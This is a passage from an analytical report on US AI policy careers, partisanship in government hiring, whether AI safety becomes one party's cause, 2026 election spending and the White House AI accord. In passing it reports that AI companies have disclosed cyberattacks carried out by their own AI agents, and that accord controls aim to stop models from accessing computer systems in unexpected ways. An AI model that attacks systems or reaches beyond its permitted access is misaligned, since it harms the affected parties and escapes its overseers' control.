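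Within weeks, OPM softened the requirement by telling agencies that they couldn't reject applicants for leaving the essays blank or use the answers as an ideological test. Three unions sued in a federal court in Massachusetts in November 2025, arguing that the question still amounted to a loyalty test and violated the First Amendment. An applicant who gets the question can write about an executive order relevant to the job, such as one on AI security, without professing support for the president.

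In September 2026, OPM director Scott Kupor promoted federal careers alongside conservative influencers such as Benny Johnson, according to *Trump Official Teams Up With Right-Wing Influencers*, a report by the left-leaning news site Talking Points Memo. Recruiting from one side's audience doesn't mean rejecting the other side's applicants, but it affects who applies, and a young Democrat might conclude that the government doesn't want them.

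The evidence of direct screening is firmer. In January 2025 the Associated Press reported that Trump's incoming team had asked career staff on loan to the National Security Council how they had voted, whom they had donated to and what they had posted online. The new national security adviser then sent about 160 of them home while he reviewed the staff. Temporary assignments to the White House are among the best routes to influence for career officials, so a party label can limit a career even when it doesn't threaten the official's job.

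Aides to George W. Bush's attorney general also illegally considered politics when filling career posts, the Justice Department's inspector general found in 2008. One of them, Monica Goodling, had asked candidates what made them want to serve Bush. By the time the report came out, she had resigned and the candidates she had turned down had lost their chance. Political tests for career posts are banned, but the ban often takes effect too late to help the candidates who were rejected.

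### Declaring a party or staying unlabelled

Declaring a party early gives a person access to candidates and members of Congress, who hire people with similar politics, give them responsibility quickly and remember them when they win office. Trust matters particularly in a White House, where an aide may have two hours to decide whose advice to take. For a young person without unusual expertise, a party network may be the only realistic route to an appointment.

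A person with no party label can apply for more jobs, though fewer of them are senior. Suppose each party governs half the time. A labelled candidate has a chance *L* of holding an appointment while their own party governs and no chance otherwise, so their average chance is *L*/2. An unlabelled candidate has a chance *U* under either party. If the posts are equally influential, staying unlabelled is better only when *U* is more than half of *L*. If the unlabelled candidate's posts are half as influential, *U* must be larger than *L*, which is unlikely.

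Anyone set on a political appointment has reason to take on a party label. Someone who would be just as happy in a career post has reason to stay unlabelled, because the civil service is open to them under either party and a label adds little there. Recognised technical experts also need a label less, since administrations of both parties may want them.

A person can take on a party label at any point but can rarely get rid of it, so someone undecided in late 2026 can reasonably wait a few months, but not until after the 2028 election if they want a post at the start of the next administration.

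80,000 Hours warns that campaign workers can drift towards party loyalty and start to treat the party's success as the goal. It suggests that people who are not very ideological and are somewhat wary of politics may be better suited to the work because they are less prone to this. Anyone who takes a campaign job could try to guard against the drift by deciding in advance which AI policies would make them resign.

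The choice is hardest for someone whose convictions don't fit the party in power. Pretending to agree is a bad plan, because vetters read old online posts and a successful candidate would have to promote policies they oppose. In a technical career job, they would still have to carry out the administration's lawful policies, but wouldn't have to defend them in public or claim to believe in them.

Views on AI vary within each party. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, wants a stronger federal testing centre, while Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, vetoed an AI safety bill written by a legislator from his own party. A conservative who disagrees with Trump only about AI could therefore work for a Republican like Obernolte and build the standing to join a later administration. A committed Democrat, whose disagreements with Trump go beyond AI, would do better in a career post, a Democratic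 office in Congress or a think tank if they want to work on AI risk before 2029.

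## Whether AI safety becomes one party's cause

Someone can spend years avoiding a party label and still end up with one if the public or officials come to identify AI safety with one party. Politicians in the other party would then have a reason to oppose it whatever its merits. AI safety hasn't become partisan among voters. In late 2026, most supporters of both parties want stricter rules for AI. The link to one party is stronger among donors and in the White House, while both parties in Congress are divided internally.

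### How climate change became a party issue

Action on climate change once had support in both parties. In 1988 George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised as a presidential candidate to fight the greenhouse effect, and in 1992 he signed the UN climate treaty. In Gallup polls of the late 1990s, about half of Republicans and half of Democrats said the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three quarters of Democrats said so, but only about two fifths of Republicans. In January 2020, 78% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans told the Pew Research Center that climate change should be a top priority for the president and Congress.

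Leading politicians did much to create this gap. Few people have time to study climate science, so they tend to follow politicians they already trust. Al Gore, President Clinton's vice president, became the best-known advocate of action, and George W. Bush, who had beaten him in 2000, rejected the Kyoto Protocol that Gore had helped negotiate. The sociologists Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins analysed public concern about climate change from 2002 to 2010 and found that signals from political leaders had a strong effect on it, while publicising the science had very little.

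A president can divide the parties just by taking up a subject, because senators from the other party don't want to give him a victory. The political scientist Frances Lee examined Senate votes from 1981 to 2004 and found that the parties disagreed more on issues the president had taken up, even when the issue had little to do with left or right.

Donors can make it risky for politicians to break with their party. From 2008, Americans for Prosperity, a group backed by the industrialists Charles and David Koch, asked politicians to sign a pledge against climate taxes, and nearly all who signed were Republicans. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina who had proposed a carbon tax, lost his 2010 primary by a wide margin.

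Appointments and wording also mattered. Philip Cooney, a former oil industry lobbyist, became chief of staff of the White House environmental council under George W. Bush and edited government climate reports to make the science sound less certain. He resigned in 2005, days after the New York Times reported this, and took a job at ExxonMobil. In 2002, the Republican pollster Frank Luntz advised his party to keep stressing scientific uncertainty. Republicans later attacked the Democrats' main climate bill as an energy tax.

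AI safety may become partisan more slowly than climate change did. Oil and coal companies were concentrated in states that were becoming more Republican, whereas most leading AI companies are in California and disagree with each other about regulation. The danger has also become visible sooner, since AI companies have already disclosed cyberattacks by their own AI agents.

### What ties AI safety to the Democrats

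Biden gave AI safety its first strong link to one party. His 2023 order on AI, since revoked, was the main federal attempt to monitor the most powerful models, and the Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal it. After Biden left office, Anthropic hired several of his officials, including his AI adviser Ben Buchanan, Elizabeth Kelly, and Tarun Chhabra, who had run technology policy at the National Security Council.

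David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, attacked Anthropic in October 2025 after its co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of what AI might become. Sacks accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit a company they are supposed to restrain. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that it agreed with the administration on many points and that the California law it had supported exempted smaller developers.

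That answered the complaint about start-ups well, but it didn't address Anthropic's link to a party, which came from the people it had hired and the laws it had backed. Trump himself repeated the charge of partisanship in February 2026, calling the company "leftwing".

Sacks made safety advocates his main target, which is odd because they are generally more pro-technology than the people who want to restrict AI to protect jobs. In an October 2025 essay, *The Devil You Know*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht suggested that they were the safest group to attack. There were no effective altruists in the Republican Party and no AI safety senators. If Sacks had been as dismissive of worries about jobs or mental health, powerful Republicans in Congress would have turned on him.

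The industry's biggest donors mostly support Republicans. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million in this election cycle and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $50 million, in both cases mostly to Republicans. Some of this money went to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate with candidates. The network wants light federal regulation that would override state laws.

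Leading the Future was meant to be bipartisan. It has one arm for Democratic candidates and another for Republicans, and one of its two leaders is a former Democratic aide, according to HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). But its only named Democratic donor, the investor Ron Conway, distanced himself from it in October 2026.

### What voters think

Voters in both parties are worried about AI, although Democrats are more worried. The table draws on three polls from the weeks before the midterm elections. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a national poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, from The Pulse of NH, gives results from a national poll for ABC News and the Washington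 Post. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) covers likely voters in Georgia.

| View | Poll reported by | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too quickly | Labow | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Washington isn't doing enough to regulate AI | The Pulse of NH | 80% | 54% | 26 |
| Government should do more to regulate AI (Georgia) | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution | 82% | 61% | 21 |
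| AI is bad for society | The Pulse of NH | 63% | 47% | 16 |
| High risk that AI's growth leads to human extinction | The Pulse of NH | 40% | 24% | 16 |

These gaps are smaller than the gap of about 35 points in Gallup's climate polling by 2008, and much smaller than the 57 points in Pew's 2020 poll, though the comparison is rough because the questions differ. Most Republicans and most Democrats think AI is moving too fast and the government should do more about it. Similar shares of both parties also told AP-NORC that the government should prioritize keeping AI under human control.

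Agreement on the principle of AI safety may not last once safety requires trade-offs. In a September poll for Politico, 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries. Trump's voters were particularly keen to stay ahead, according to *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026). A Republican who wants safe AI in general might therefore oppose a law that seems likely to help China.

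Republicans also disagree with each other about Trump's handling of AI. In the ABC and Washington Post poll, 80% of Republicans who identify with his MAGA movement approved of it, compared with 49% of other Republicans.

Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. In September a New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small lead on the issue (Rothschild 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*), while Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant one. AP-NORC found 23% trusting Democrats more and 21% trusting Republicans more, a tie given the margin of error. In the ABC and Washington Post poll, Democrats moved from a rough tie in April to a 26% to 19% lead by mid-October, but 49% trusted neither party. This modest shift towards the Democrats could reflect Trump's general unpopularity.

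It is also unclear how much voters care about AI. Before the election, HR News noted that voters didn't rank it high among the issues that decided their votes. Afterwards, 56% of voters in an exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But people tend to call a subject important when asked about it directly, and many of these voters were probably thinking of their electricity bills. Someone who objects to a nearby data centre may have no opinion on whether the government should test models for loss of control.

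### Divisions inside both parties in Congress

The most famous evidence that AI regulation isn't a party issue is the Senate's 99–1 vote on July 1, 2025, to remove a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws from Trump's main budget bill. The House had passed the bill with the moratorium in it. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, led the effort to remove it, and 17 Republican governors had written to oppose it.

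The vote overstates the agreement. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, also voted to remove it, because his compromise with Blackburn had collapsed and he was going to lose. Leicht thinks the technology investors and officials allied with Trump had stopped fighting for the moratorium as soon as it drew wide attention. Many opponents cared mainly about children's safety, artists' rights or the powers of the states. So the vote is good evidence that many Republicans won't give AI companies whatever they want, but weaker evidence that they would vote for rules on extreme risks.

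Some Republicans have gone further and proposed legislation. In September 2025 Josh Hawley of Missouri and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to put their most advanced systems through a federal testing programme. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, has a bill on evaluating AI for nuclear risks. Leicht cautioned that legislators risk almost nothing by introducing a bill that is unlikely to pass, and that they might act differently if they had to govern.

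Democrats disagree too, sometimes about bills that safety advocates might be expected to like. In June 2026 the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released a nearly 300-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would turn the most ambitious state rules on frontier AI into federal law, make them easier to enforce, and strengthen the government's testing centre. In exchange, it would override many state laws on AI development.

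Prominent safety groups rejected the draft. According to Leicht in *The Flood*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group connected to the pro-regulation Public First network, ran advertisements against Trahan that hardly mentioned the safety provisions. He attributes the opposition partly to the alliance that had defeated the moratorium, which included trade unions, child safety groups and right-wing populists. Most of them would never give up state laws in return for federal rules on extreme risks. The advocates also expected a better deal later as public concern grew. Both reasons are understandable, but a legislator might conclude from this that working with the other party on AI safety brings attacks from AI safety groups.

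Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, which will probably push the parties further apart. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) contrasts their plans with the record of the outgoing Republican Congress, which passed no restrictions on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, wants to ban the development of superintelligent AI. *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026) notes that Trump can veto whatever passes, though Sanders thinks Trump may be persuadable because he "changes his mind every day".

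Democrats and Republicans have some room to agree. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, counts members of both parties among the supporters of bills that would require frontier developers to follow a framework for managing risks. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need Republican votes to pass them, and Trump could still veto them. Democrats can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Republican help, but if those hearings are mostly about Trump's ties to AI companies, Republicans may start to treat AI oversight as an attack on him.

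### AI money in the 2026 elections

Public First, the main rival to Leading the Future, tries to be bipartisan. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican one, founded it in 2025 with separate committees for Democratic and Republican candidates. Maloy, one of the Republicans it supported, once worked for Stewart. However, Public First's donors include Anthropic, which Trump calls left-wing, so critics can easily connect the two.

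Both networks could claim success in November. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates had won, with two races undecided, when NDTV Profit published *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The win rates of 59% and 85% can't be compared fairly because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats.

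The two networks fought hardest in a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Alex Bores had written New York's law on frontier AI, and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Public First spent $15 million to help him, but he lost to Micah Lasher. Leicht points out that Lasher had been the favourite from the start, so the result is weak evidence of what the money did.

The side backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by November 4, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Committees linked to Leading the Future spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the count, on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points.

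Democrats did very well in the election generally, and most Republicans backed by either side's AI money lost, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, so this isn't clearly a public verdict against the AI industry. Several of the Republicans Public First backed also lost, while its Democrats did better, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

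As a result, the members of Congress indebted to AI safety donors are probably more heavily Democratic than Public First intended. The new members include Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, both Democrats who wrote well-known state AI laws. They will bring expertise to the House and also be the first people many Republicans there associate with AI safety.

Campaign spending didn't reliably win candidates' agreement either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the Florida governorship, and he then came out in favour of state AI regulation. Leicht had predicted in October 2025 that the industry couldn't repeat the crypto lobby's success, because few voters care about crypto and many would come to care about AI. The Intercept's analysis, cited by HR News, supports his prediction. The two AI networks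 put $50.7 million into primaries and then largely withdrew, with only 5% of their direct spending going to contested general elections.

### The White House and its voluntary accord

White House officials have been more hostile to AI safety advocates than Republican voters or legislators have, but they haven't rejected safety measures altogether. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord under which the companies would accept internal and external reviews (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

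The accord now has deadlines. Officials met the signatories on December 3, and the companies agreed to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year to monitor model safety. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* adds that the controls are meant to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways.

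Safety advocates have asked for measures like these for years, but they wanted them to be legally binding. The accord gives the government no way to punish a company that misses a deadline.

Trump's statements on AI are inconsistent. He has called warnings about AI a "hoax", but on November 19 he told Asian and Pacific leaders that "we have to watch it" and that AI had some bad elements. In the same speech, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026), he rejected "globalist regulation" and anything else that would stifle AI.

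When a president holds both views, Republicans can support safety work that he can call his own. A Republican can more easily defend an auditor the White House asked for than the same auditor in a Democratic bill. But the parties could settle into opposing positions, with Republicans defending the accord as enough and Democrats demanding a law. Congress might then pass nothing, even if both parties agreed that AI is dangerous.

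### What one person's choice adds

One person's choice of job has almost no effect on how the country sees AI safety, because voters don't know the names of most appointees, let alone career staff. It matters more among the few thousand people in Washington who work on AI policy, because opponents can use a handful of names as evidence that AI safety belongs to one party. Sacks, for example, made Anthropic look partisan by pointing to a few former Biden officials who worked there.

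Some people worry that a large, visible group of safety-minded appointees in one administration could prompt the next one to undo their work. The Trump administration's removal of Collin Burns from the testing centre because of his past employer seems to support this. Trump also revoked Biden's AI order on his first day, but he would probably have done so whoever had staffed the White House, since he revoked 77 other Biden orders and memoranda that day, on subjects from immigration to ethics rules.

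The testing centre is a better test, because it also came from Biden's AI team, yet Trump's officials renamed it and kept it. This suggests that a new administration considers what a programme does and whether it can present the programme as its own, as well as who started it. Burns's case also fits the theory poorly, but for a different reason, because he was one person in a Republican administration and didn't belong to a large group.

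The worry about concentration is plausible but unproven, and there has been only one change of president since AI safety became a major subject in Washington. The worry applies best to a future Democratic administration that recruited most of its AI officials from the same few organisations. Leicht argues, in discussing donors, that opponents can easily attack a tight cluster of effective altruist groups, and the same argument applies to staff.

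The usual reply is that if safety-minded people stay out of government, nobody there will defend the issue. Leicht's account supports this, since he argues that Sacks could attack safety advocates freely because they had no allies in Sacks's party. The AI Action Plan also supports it, since the plan might not have assigned work on dangerous models to the testing centre without an appointee like Dean Ball to draft it.

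The reply is strongest for Republican administrations, where such people are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 officials known for their interest in AI safety would serve under a Democratic president and three under a Republican one. Adding a Democrat would increase the first group by about 3% and make it slightly easier to caricature, while adding a Republican would increase the second by a third and make the caricature harder to believe. The additional Republican would also face a greater risk of losing the job, as Burns did.

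A career post does the least to tie AI safety to a party, because career staff serve under presidents of both parties. But career officials can't campaign for a policy in public or negotiate independently with members of Congress. If everyone who cared about AI safety went into the civil service, opponents would struggle to call it a Democratic cause, but it would have few defenders when the president's advisers decided what to cut.

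### Strategies for the field

People in the field disagree about what to do, and much of the disagreement is over whether public attention helps.

One approach is to keep AI safety technical and out of party politics as far as possible. Its supporters can point to Congress's tendency to pass bipartisan bills when few people are watching, which the writers Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias have called "Secret Congress". Leicht made a related argument in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, a September 2025 essay in his newsletter *Threading the Needle*, warning that the field couldn't control the political forces it was mobilising. This approach still suits model testing and technical standards, but it is too late for most legislation, since AI featured in the midterm campaigns and in more than 40 local votes on data centres.

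Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* takes the opposite view, that the field may need a broader base to get what it wants. An essay on an effective altruism forum, *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?*, argues that populist anger at AI is growing anyway and that reformers should work with it, even if some of their allies make them uncomfortable. The November results give this some support, because candidates who ran against technology companies did well. But a movement mostly about jobs and electricity prices may win laws on those issues and leave extreme risks unaddressed.

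Leicht prefers to build support separately within each political camp. In 2025 he wanted safety advocates to make a deal with Trump's technology allies that would give the industry a single federal standard in return for rules on frontier safety. He thought that if those allies lost influence, populists who understood the technology less would replace them. By 2026 he was arguing that donors should fund many independent groups, so that a hawkish Republican, a pro-technology moderate and a left-wing populist could each hear the case from someone they trusted. He expects these groups to fight each other at times and thinks the competition would be healthy.

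Judd Rosenblatt's experience trying to interest Republicans in AI safety supports this advice. By November 2024 he was warning that left-leaning advocates didn't understand how unacceptable the right found some of the causes they attached to AI safety. He asked them to consider whether Democrats would support AI safety if it also meant banning gay marriage.

Still, advocates need not disguise their politics. In *The current AI strategic landscape*, a longtime left-wing campaigner wrote that a split between left and right would be disastrous and suggested arguments that might appeal to conservatives, but had no interest in pretending to be one. The better way to reach conservatives is to have other conservatives make the case.

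The alternative is to side with the Democrats, who are more receptive at the moment. Leicht rejects this option but presents the case for it fairly. The argument is that Democrats will drive technology regulation and that no Democrat can win a majority while opposing the unions, child safety groups and public opinion all at once, so safety advocates should join that coalition and fund it. The midterms strengthened this argument. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser quoted in the syndicated report that NDTV Profit carried, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than the industry's money.

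But siding with the Democrats can't produce a federal law before 2029 without Republican votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. If Democrats then pass a law in 2029, a Republican majority could repeal it in the 2030s. Building support within each party looks like the better strategy for at least the next two years. Leicht's version of this strategy spreads money across many groups, but he offers little evidence that doing so reduces the backlash. If those groups ask for different things, legislators may also choose whichever demand costs the industry least.

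People working on AI safety don't all need to follow the same strategy. A Democrat who joins a congressional office in January 2027 can help write a bill, but the bill will need a Republican co-sponsor with staff who understand the subject. Few people with a background in AI safety could take a job on that staff, so a conservative who can do it credibly may contribute more than another Democrat with the same skills.

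## What career advisers said before and after 2025

Much of the published advice on government careers predates the dismissals of 2025. Advice on which route to prefer has barely changed since then, because advisers already favoured political appointments over junior civil service jobs. Their advice has changed more on how secure a career post is and how soon to start working on AI.

### The guides and their dates

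Five texts cover most of this advice. The oldest is 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019). 80,000 Hours revised it in July 2023 without marking most of the changes, so the article is good evidence of the advice in mid-2023 but not in 2019. *U.S. Executive branch appointments* dates from the weeks between the November 2020 election and Biden's inauguration. Its author had been a career civil servant at a cabinet-level agency for about ten years.

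The other three appeared after Trump returned to office. In *Ask a career advisor*, an 80,000 Hours newsletter column from around the end of February 2025, an adviser answered a federal employee who worked on AI policy. 80,000 Hours published its guide to AI policy institutions in November 2025 and later updated it to cover events up to January 2026. Its career review of government AI jobs is undated, but it was online by June 2026 and had changed slightly by October. 80,000 Hours wrote four of the five texts, so the comparison mostly reflects one organisation's views.

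| Text | Date | Which route | Party ties | Security of a career post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *U.S. Executive branch appointments* | Winter 2020–21 | Appointments, for more impact | Serving one party closes most doors in the other | Protected, and can last through many administrations |
| 80,000 Hours, article | Revised July 2023 | Appointees have most influence; avoid entry-level executive jobs | Can wait until a senior political post is on offer | Mostly assumed |
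| 80,000 Hours, column | Early 2025 | Stay in federal service if possible | Not discussed | Uncertain, with gradual stabilisation expected |
| 80,000 Hours, guide | November 2025 | White House and key departments; no general ranking of the two routes | Depends on beliefs and goals | Career staff stay through transitions |
| 80,000 Hours, review | 2026 | Appointees' jobs more impactful; avoid low-level civil service as a first step | Even a donation can tie a person to one party | Low job security in many government AI jobs |

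### Which route advisers preferred

80,000 Hours had come to prefer appointee roles by July 2023, before Trump's second term, so the same preference in the 2026 review did not begin as a reaction to that term. 80,000 Hours advised against entry-level jobs in the executive branch because people found it so hard to rise from them. It suggested getting a law degree or a relevant master's first, then entering at a higher level.

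In 2023, though, 80,000 Hours treated the two routes more as stages of one career. It called a senior career post a valuable stepping stone to a political appointment. A person could spend years as an apolitical civil servant and take a political role only if offered a very senior one, a plan that depended on civil service jobs being secure.

The 2023 article also came closest to making a numerical case for appointments. It divided the part of the federal budget that Congress sets each year by the number of people at each level, and got about $425 million a year for each political appointee and $700,000 for each federal employee. 80,000 Hours warned that this counts the same money several times. The bigger problem is that dividing the same budget by any 4,000 employees would also give $425 million each, so the calculation shows only that there are few appointees.

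The article also estimated that a federal employee in Washington would spend an average of 6% of their career in the Senior Executive Service. But its figures of about 7,000 such positions and 370,000 federal employees in Washington suggest a share closer to 2%. The number of career executives has fallen by more than a quarter since the end of the Biden administration, so the chance of reaching that level may now be even lower.

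The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that helps technology specialists into policy jobs, runs a fellowship that places people in federal agencies, Congress and think tanks. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) shows that, despite the upheavals, Horizon was still offering agency placements for its 2027 cohort, with applications due in August 2026.

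### How secure advisers thought a career was

*U.S. Executive branch appointments*, written by a civil servant, contrasted appointees, who could lose their jobs at any time, with career staff, who had legal protections. The post doesn't mention Schedule F, the forerunner of Schedule Policy/Career, which Trump had created by executive order only weeks earlier. The omission is understandable, since Biden was about to take office and soon revoked the order. The 2023 article warned that elections made career progress unpredictable, but it was referring to promotion more than to job loss.

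Public opinion was similar. In February 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that young people worried by private-sector layoffs were turning to government work for stability. TikTok videos tagged #governmentjobs had more than 22 million views. One popular poster, who worked in public transport compliance in Chicago, liked the prospect of retiring in 20 years.

Two years later, general careers sites were giving nearly the opposite advice about federal jobs. In March, UMass Lowell's *Pros and cons of working for the federal government* (2026) recommended them to technical experts who wanted a lot of responsibility right away, help with student loans and perhaps a later return to the private sector. It told generalists who wanted long-term stability to stay away. In June, College Recruiter's *Should you work for the feds in 2026?* (2026) reported that the hiring freeze was easing but warned graduates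 not to expect a safe job for life.

Northeastern Law Magazine's *Uncle Sam Wants New Lawyers. Is The Feeling Mutual?* cautions new lawyers that the administration has dismissed many of the mentors and expert colleagues who were among the main attractions of federal service. A recruit who keeps the job may therefore learn less than earlier recruits did. This matters in AI policy, where newcomers learn much of the work from the officials around them.

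Advisers who specialise in AI were slower to revise what they wrote about job security. The November 2025 guide from 80,000 Hours still said that civil servants stay through presidential transitions, though a note added that some analysts believed the administration's policies were bringing political vetting into career hiring. The 2026 review lists low job security and high turnover among the drawbacks of government AI jobs, but that list also covers Congress and the White House, where jobs were never secure.

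The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs Emerging Tech Policy Careers, a site with detailed guides to the agencies, and 80,000 Hours recommends it. Horizon's *US Federal Agency Profiles* gives dates for the narrated versions of 20 guides. Horizon last updated 18 of these before the mass dismissals began in mid-February 2025, including those on BIS, OSTP and AI careers in the executive branch. The written versions may be newer. The guides are probably still useful on what each office does, but anyone using them should check their advice on hiring and tenure.

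Even a recent guide can contain outdated advice. In June 2026, the 80,000 Hours review still recommended the Presidential Management Fellowship, a federal programme for people with recent graduate degrees, as a way into senior offices. Trump had ordered an end to the programme in February 2025. By October 2026, the review no longer mentioned the fellowship.

### When to join

In its 2023 article, 80,000 Hours expected AI to transform society over the coming decades and mostly advised a long preparation. For example, a reader might get a master's or law degree, work on unrelated subjects at the Defense Department for a while, and move into AI policy later. But 80,000 Hours added that growing interest in AI might make it better to work on the technology directly.

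By November 2025, 80,000 Hours was giving separate advice to people who expected the most important decisions to come within three to five years. It suggested they consider congressional staff jobs, which often require only a bachelor's degree, and noted that a strong performer could rise from intern to an influential policy job in two or three years. Someone who started as an intern in January 2027 might have such a job by early 2030. The master's graduate who joined an agency at GS-9 in mid-2027 would be at about GS-12 by then.

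The guide also discouraged most people from starting a doctorate in the US, which can take six years or more. But it didn't recommend rushing into just any job with "AI" in the title, and it described some investment in general policy skills as still worthwhile unless readers were confident that human-level AI was fairly likely by 2027. In 80,000 Hours' experience, people more often overestimate than underestimate how long they will need to become useful in AI policy.

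The National Career Development Association, a body for career counsellors, recommended working in state or local government until federal hiring recovers, since states perform many of the same functions, though not international affairs. For people working on AI, the usefulness of this advice depends on the subject. California and New York have their own laws on frontier AI, so a state official there could gain relevant experience now, but no state job is a close substitute for writing chip export controls.

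### Whether to declare a party

Advisers have warned about party ties throughout, but their advice has shifted towards choosing a side earlier. In 2023, 80,000 Hours suggested thinking carefully before declaring a political allegiance, and pointed out that a civil servant could put off the choice for years. The November 2025 guide listed small signals that could help or hurt a candidate, such as party registration and membership of a partisan student group, and left the decision to the reader.

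The 2026 review from 80,000 Hours is blunter about the drawback of party ties, describing people with past ties to a party as "effectively locked into that party for many roles". It also suggests working on campaigns as a way into Congress, especially with the midterms approaching. That suggestion fits someone who has already chosen a party, but an undecided reader who joins a campaign for the experience could rule themselves out of more jobs than they expect.

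80,000 Hours has also changed its mind about what a mistake could harm. In 2023 it worried that one official's bad behaviour could reflect poorly on effective altruism, a movement many of its readers belonged to. The 2026 review's first example of accidental harm is making AI safety look like one ideological camp's cause.

*U.S. Executive branch appointments* noted a version of this danger but recommended that effective altruists help each other win appointments anyway. Its author collected names through an online form to match applicants with people who could recommend them to the Biden team. One commenter was uneasy about giving personal details to an anonymous account until another user vouched for the author. After the attacks on effective altruists in 2025 and 2026, a candidate would have more reason to worry about who might later see the list.

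Most advisers on the right, by contrast, write for people who have already declared a party. Before the 2024 election, Project 2025, a conservative plan for the next Republican administration, ran training courses for would-be appointees. The Stennett Report's *Presidential Transitions & Appointee Hiring* summarises one in which Ed Corrigan, who runs the Conservative Partnership Institute, and Rick Dearborn, who directed Trump's 2016 transition team, explained how to get a job. The aim was to fill the government with people committed to the president's programme.

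Another course prepared trainees for hostile colleagues. According to The Stennett Report's *Political appointees survival guide*, the speaker cited a Heritage Foundation study of 2020 political donations by career staff at USAID, the foreign aid agency. More than 96% went to Democrats, and the speaker concluded that 96% of the trainees' future colleagues had voted for the other candidate. That doesn't follow, because most people never donate, and donors tend to be more partisan. Agencies also differ. 80,000 Hours' November 2025 guide notes that people often see the State Department as left-leaning and the FBI as more conservative.

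Shortly before Trump's second term, the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, made a case for less prominent posts. Its *Five underrated appointments for the upcoming administration* argued that "personnel is policy" for obscure jobs as well as famous ones. The idea also appears outside the right, in the 2023 article from 80,000 Hours, which quotes Ed Feulner, a founder of the Heritage Foundation, making almost the same point.

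Since 2025, some on the right have recruited for career jobs as well. Scott Kupor, the OPM director who helped take away job protections, was promoting federal careers to young conservatives in September 2026. This fits the administration's view that it needs career staff it can remove, and it gives a conservative interested in AI safety a route the earlier training largely ignored.

### Whether to stay

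A federal employee who had worked on AI governance for almost four years wrote to 80,000 Hours in early 2025. They had doubted their effectiveness even before Trump returned to office, and were considering a move to the Agriculture Department, or to a company or nonprofit for the next four years.

The adviser leaned towards recommending that the official stay in government. She argued that US AI policy might be the most important means of reducing catastrophic risks from AI, and that the government already had too few people who understood the technology, a shortage she thought the political climate might worsen. She also pointed to openings at RAND and the Brookings Institution, but warned of strong competition from other departing officials. She expected some chaos to continue alongside "some gradual stabilisation", and advised against staying if the job became unbearable.

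That stabilisation didn't come in 2025, which brought more resignation offers and rounds of layoffs. The size of the workforce did settle in 2026. It shrank by 10% in Trump's first year, according to Pew, and by only about 11% in total up to September 2026, according to OPM. The two counts may not match exactly, but most of the decline clearly came early.

Job protections and leadership are still changing. The first career officials moved into Schedule Policy/Career in June 2026, and the AI testing centre kept losing its directors. Partnership for Public Service's *Precedent abandoned* reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Federal Labor Relations Authority and one inspector general's office now have political appointees below the Senate-confirmed level for the first time. Inspectors general investigate agencies independently of the agencies' leaders.

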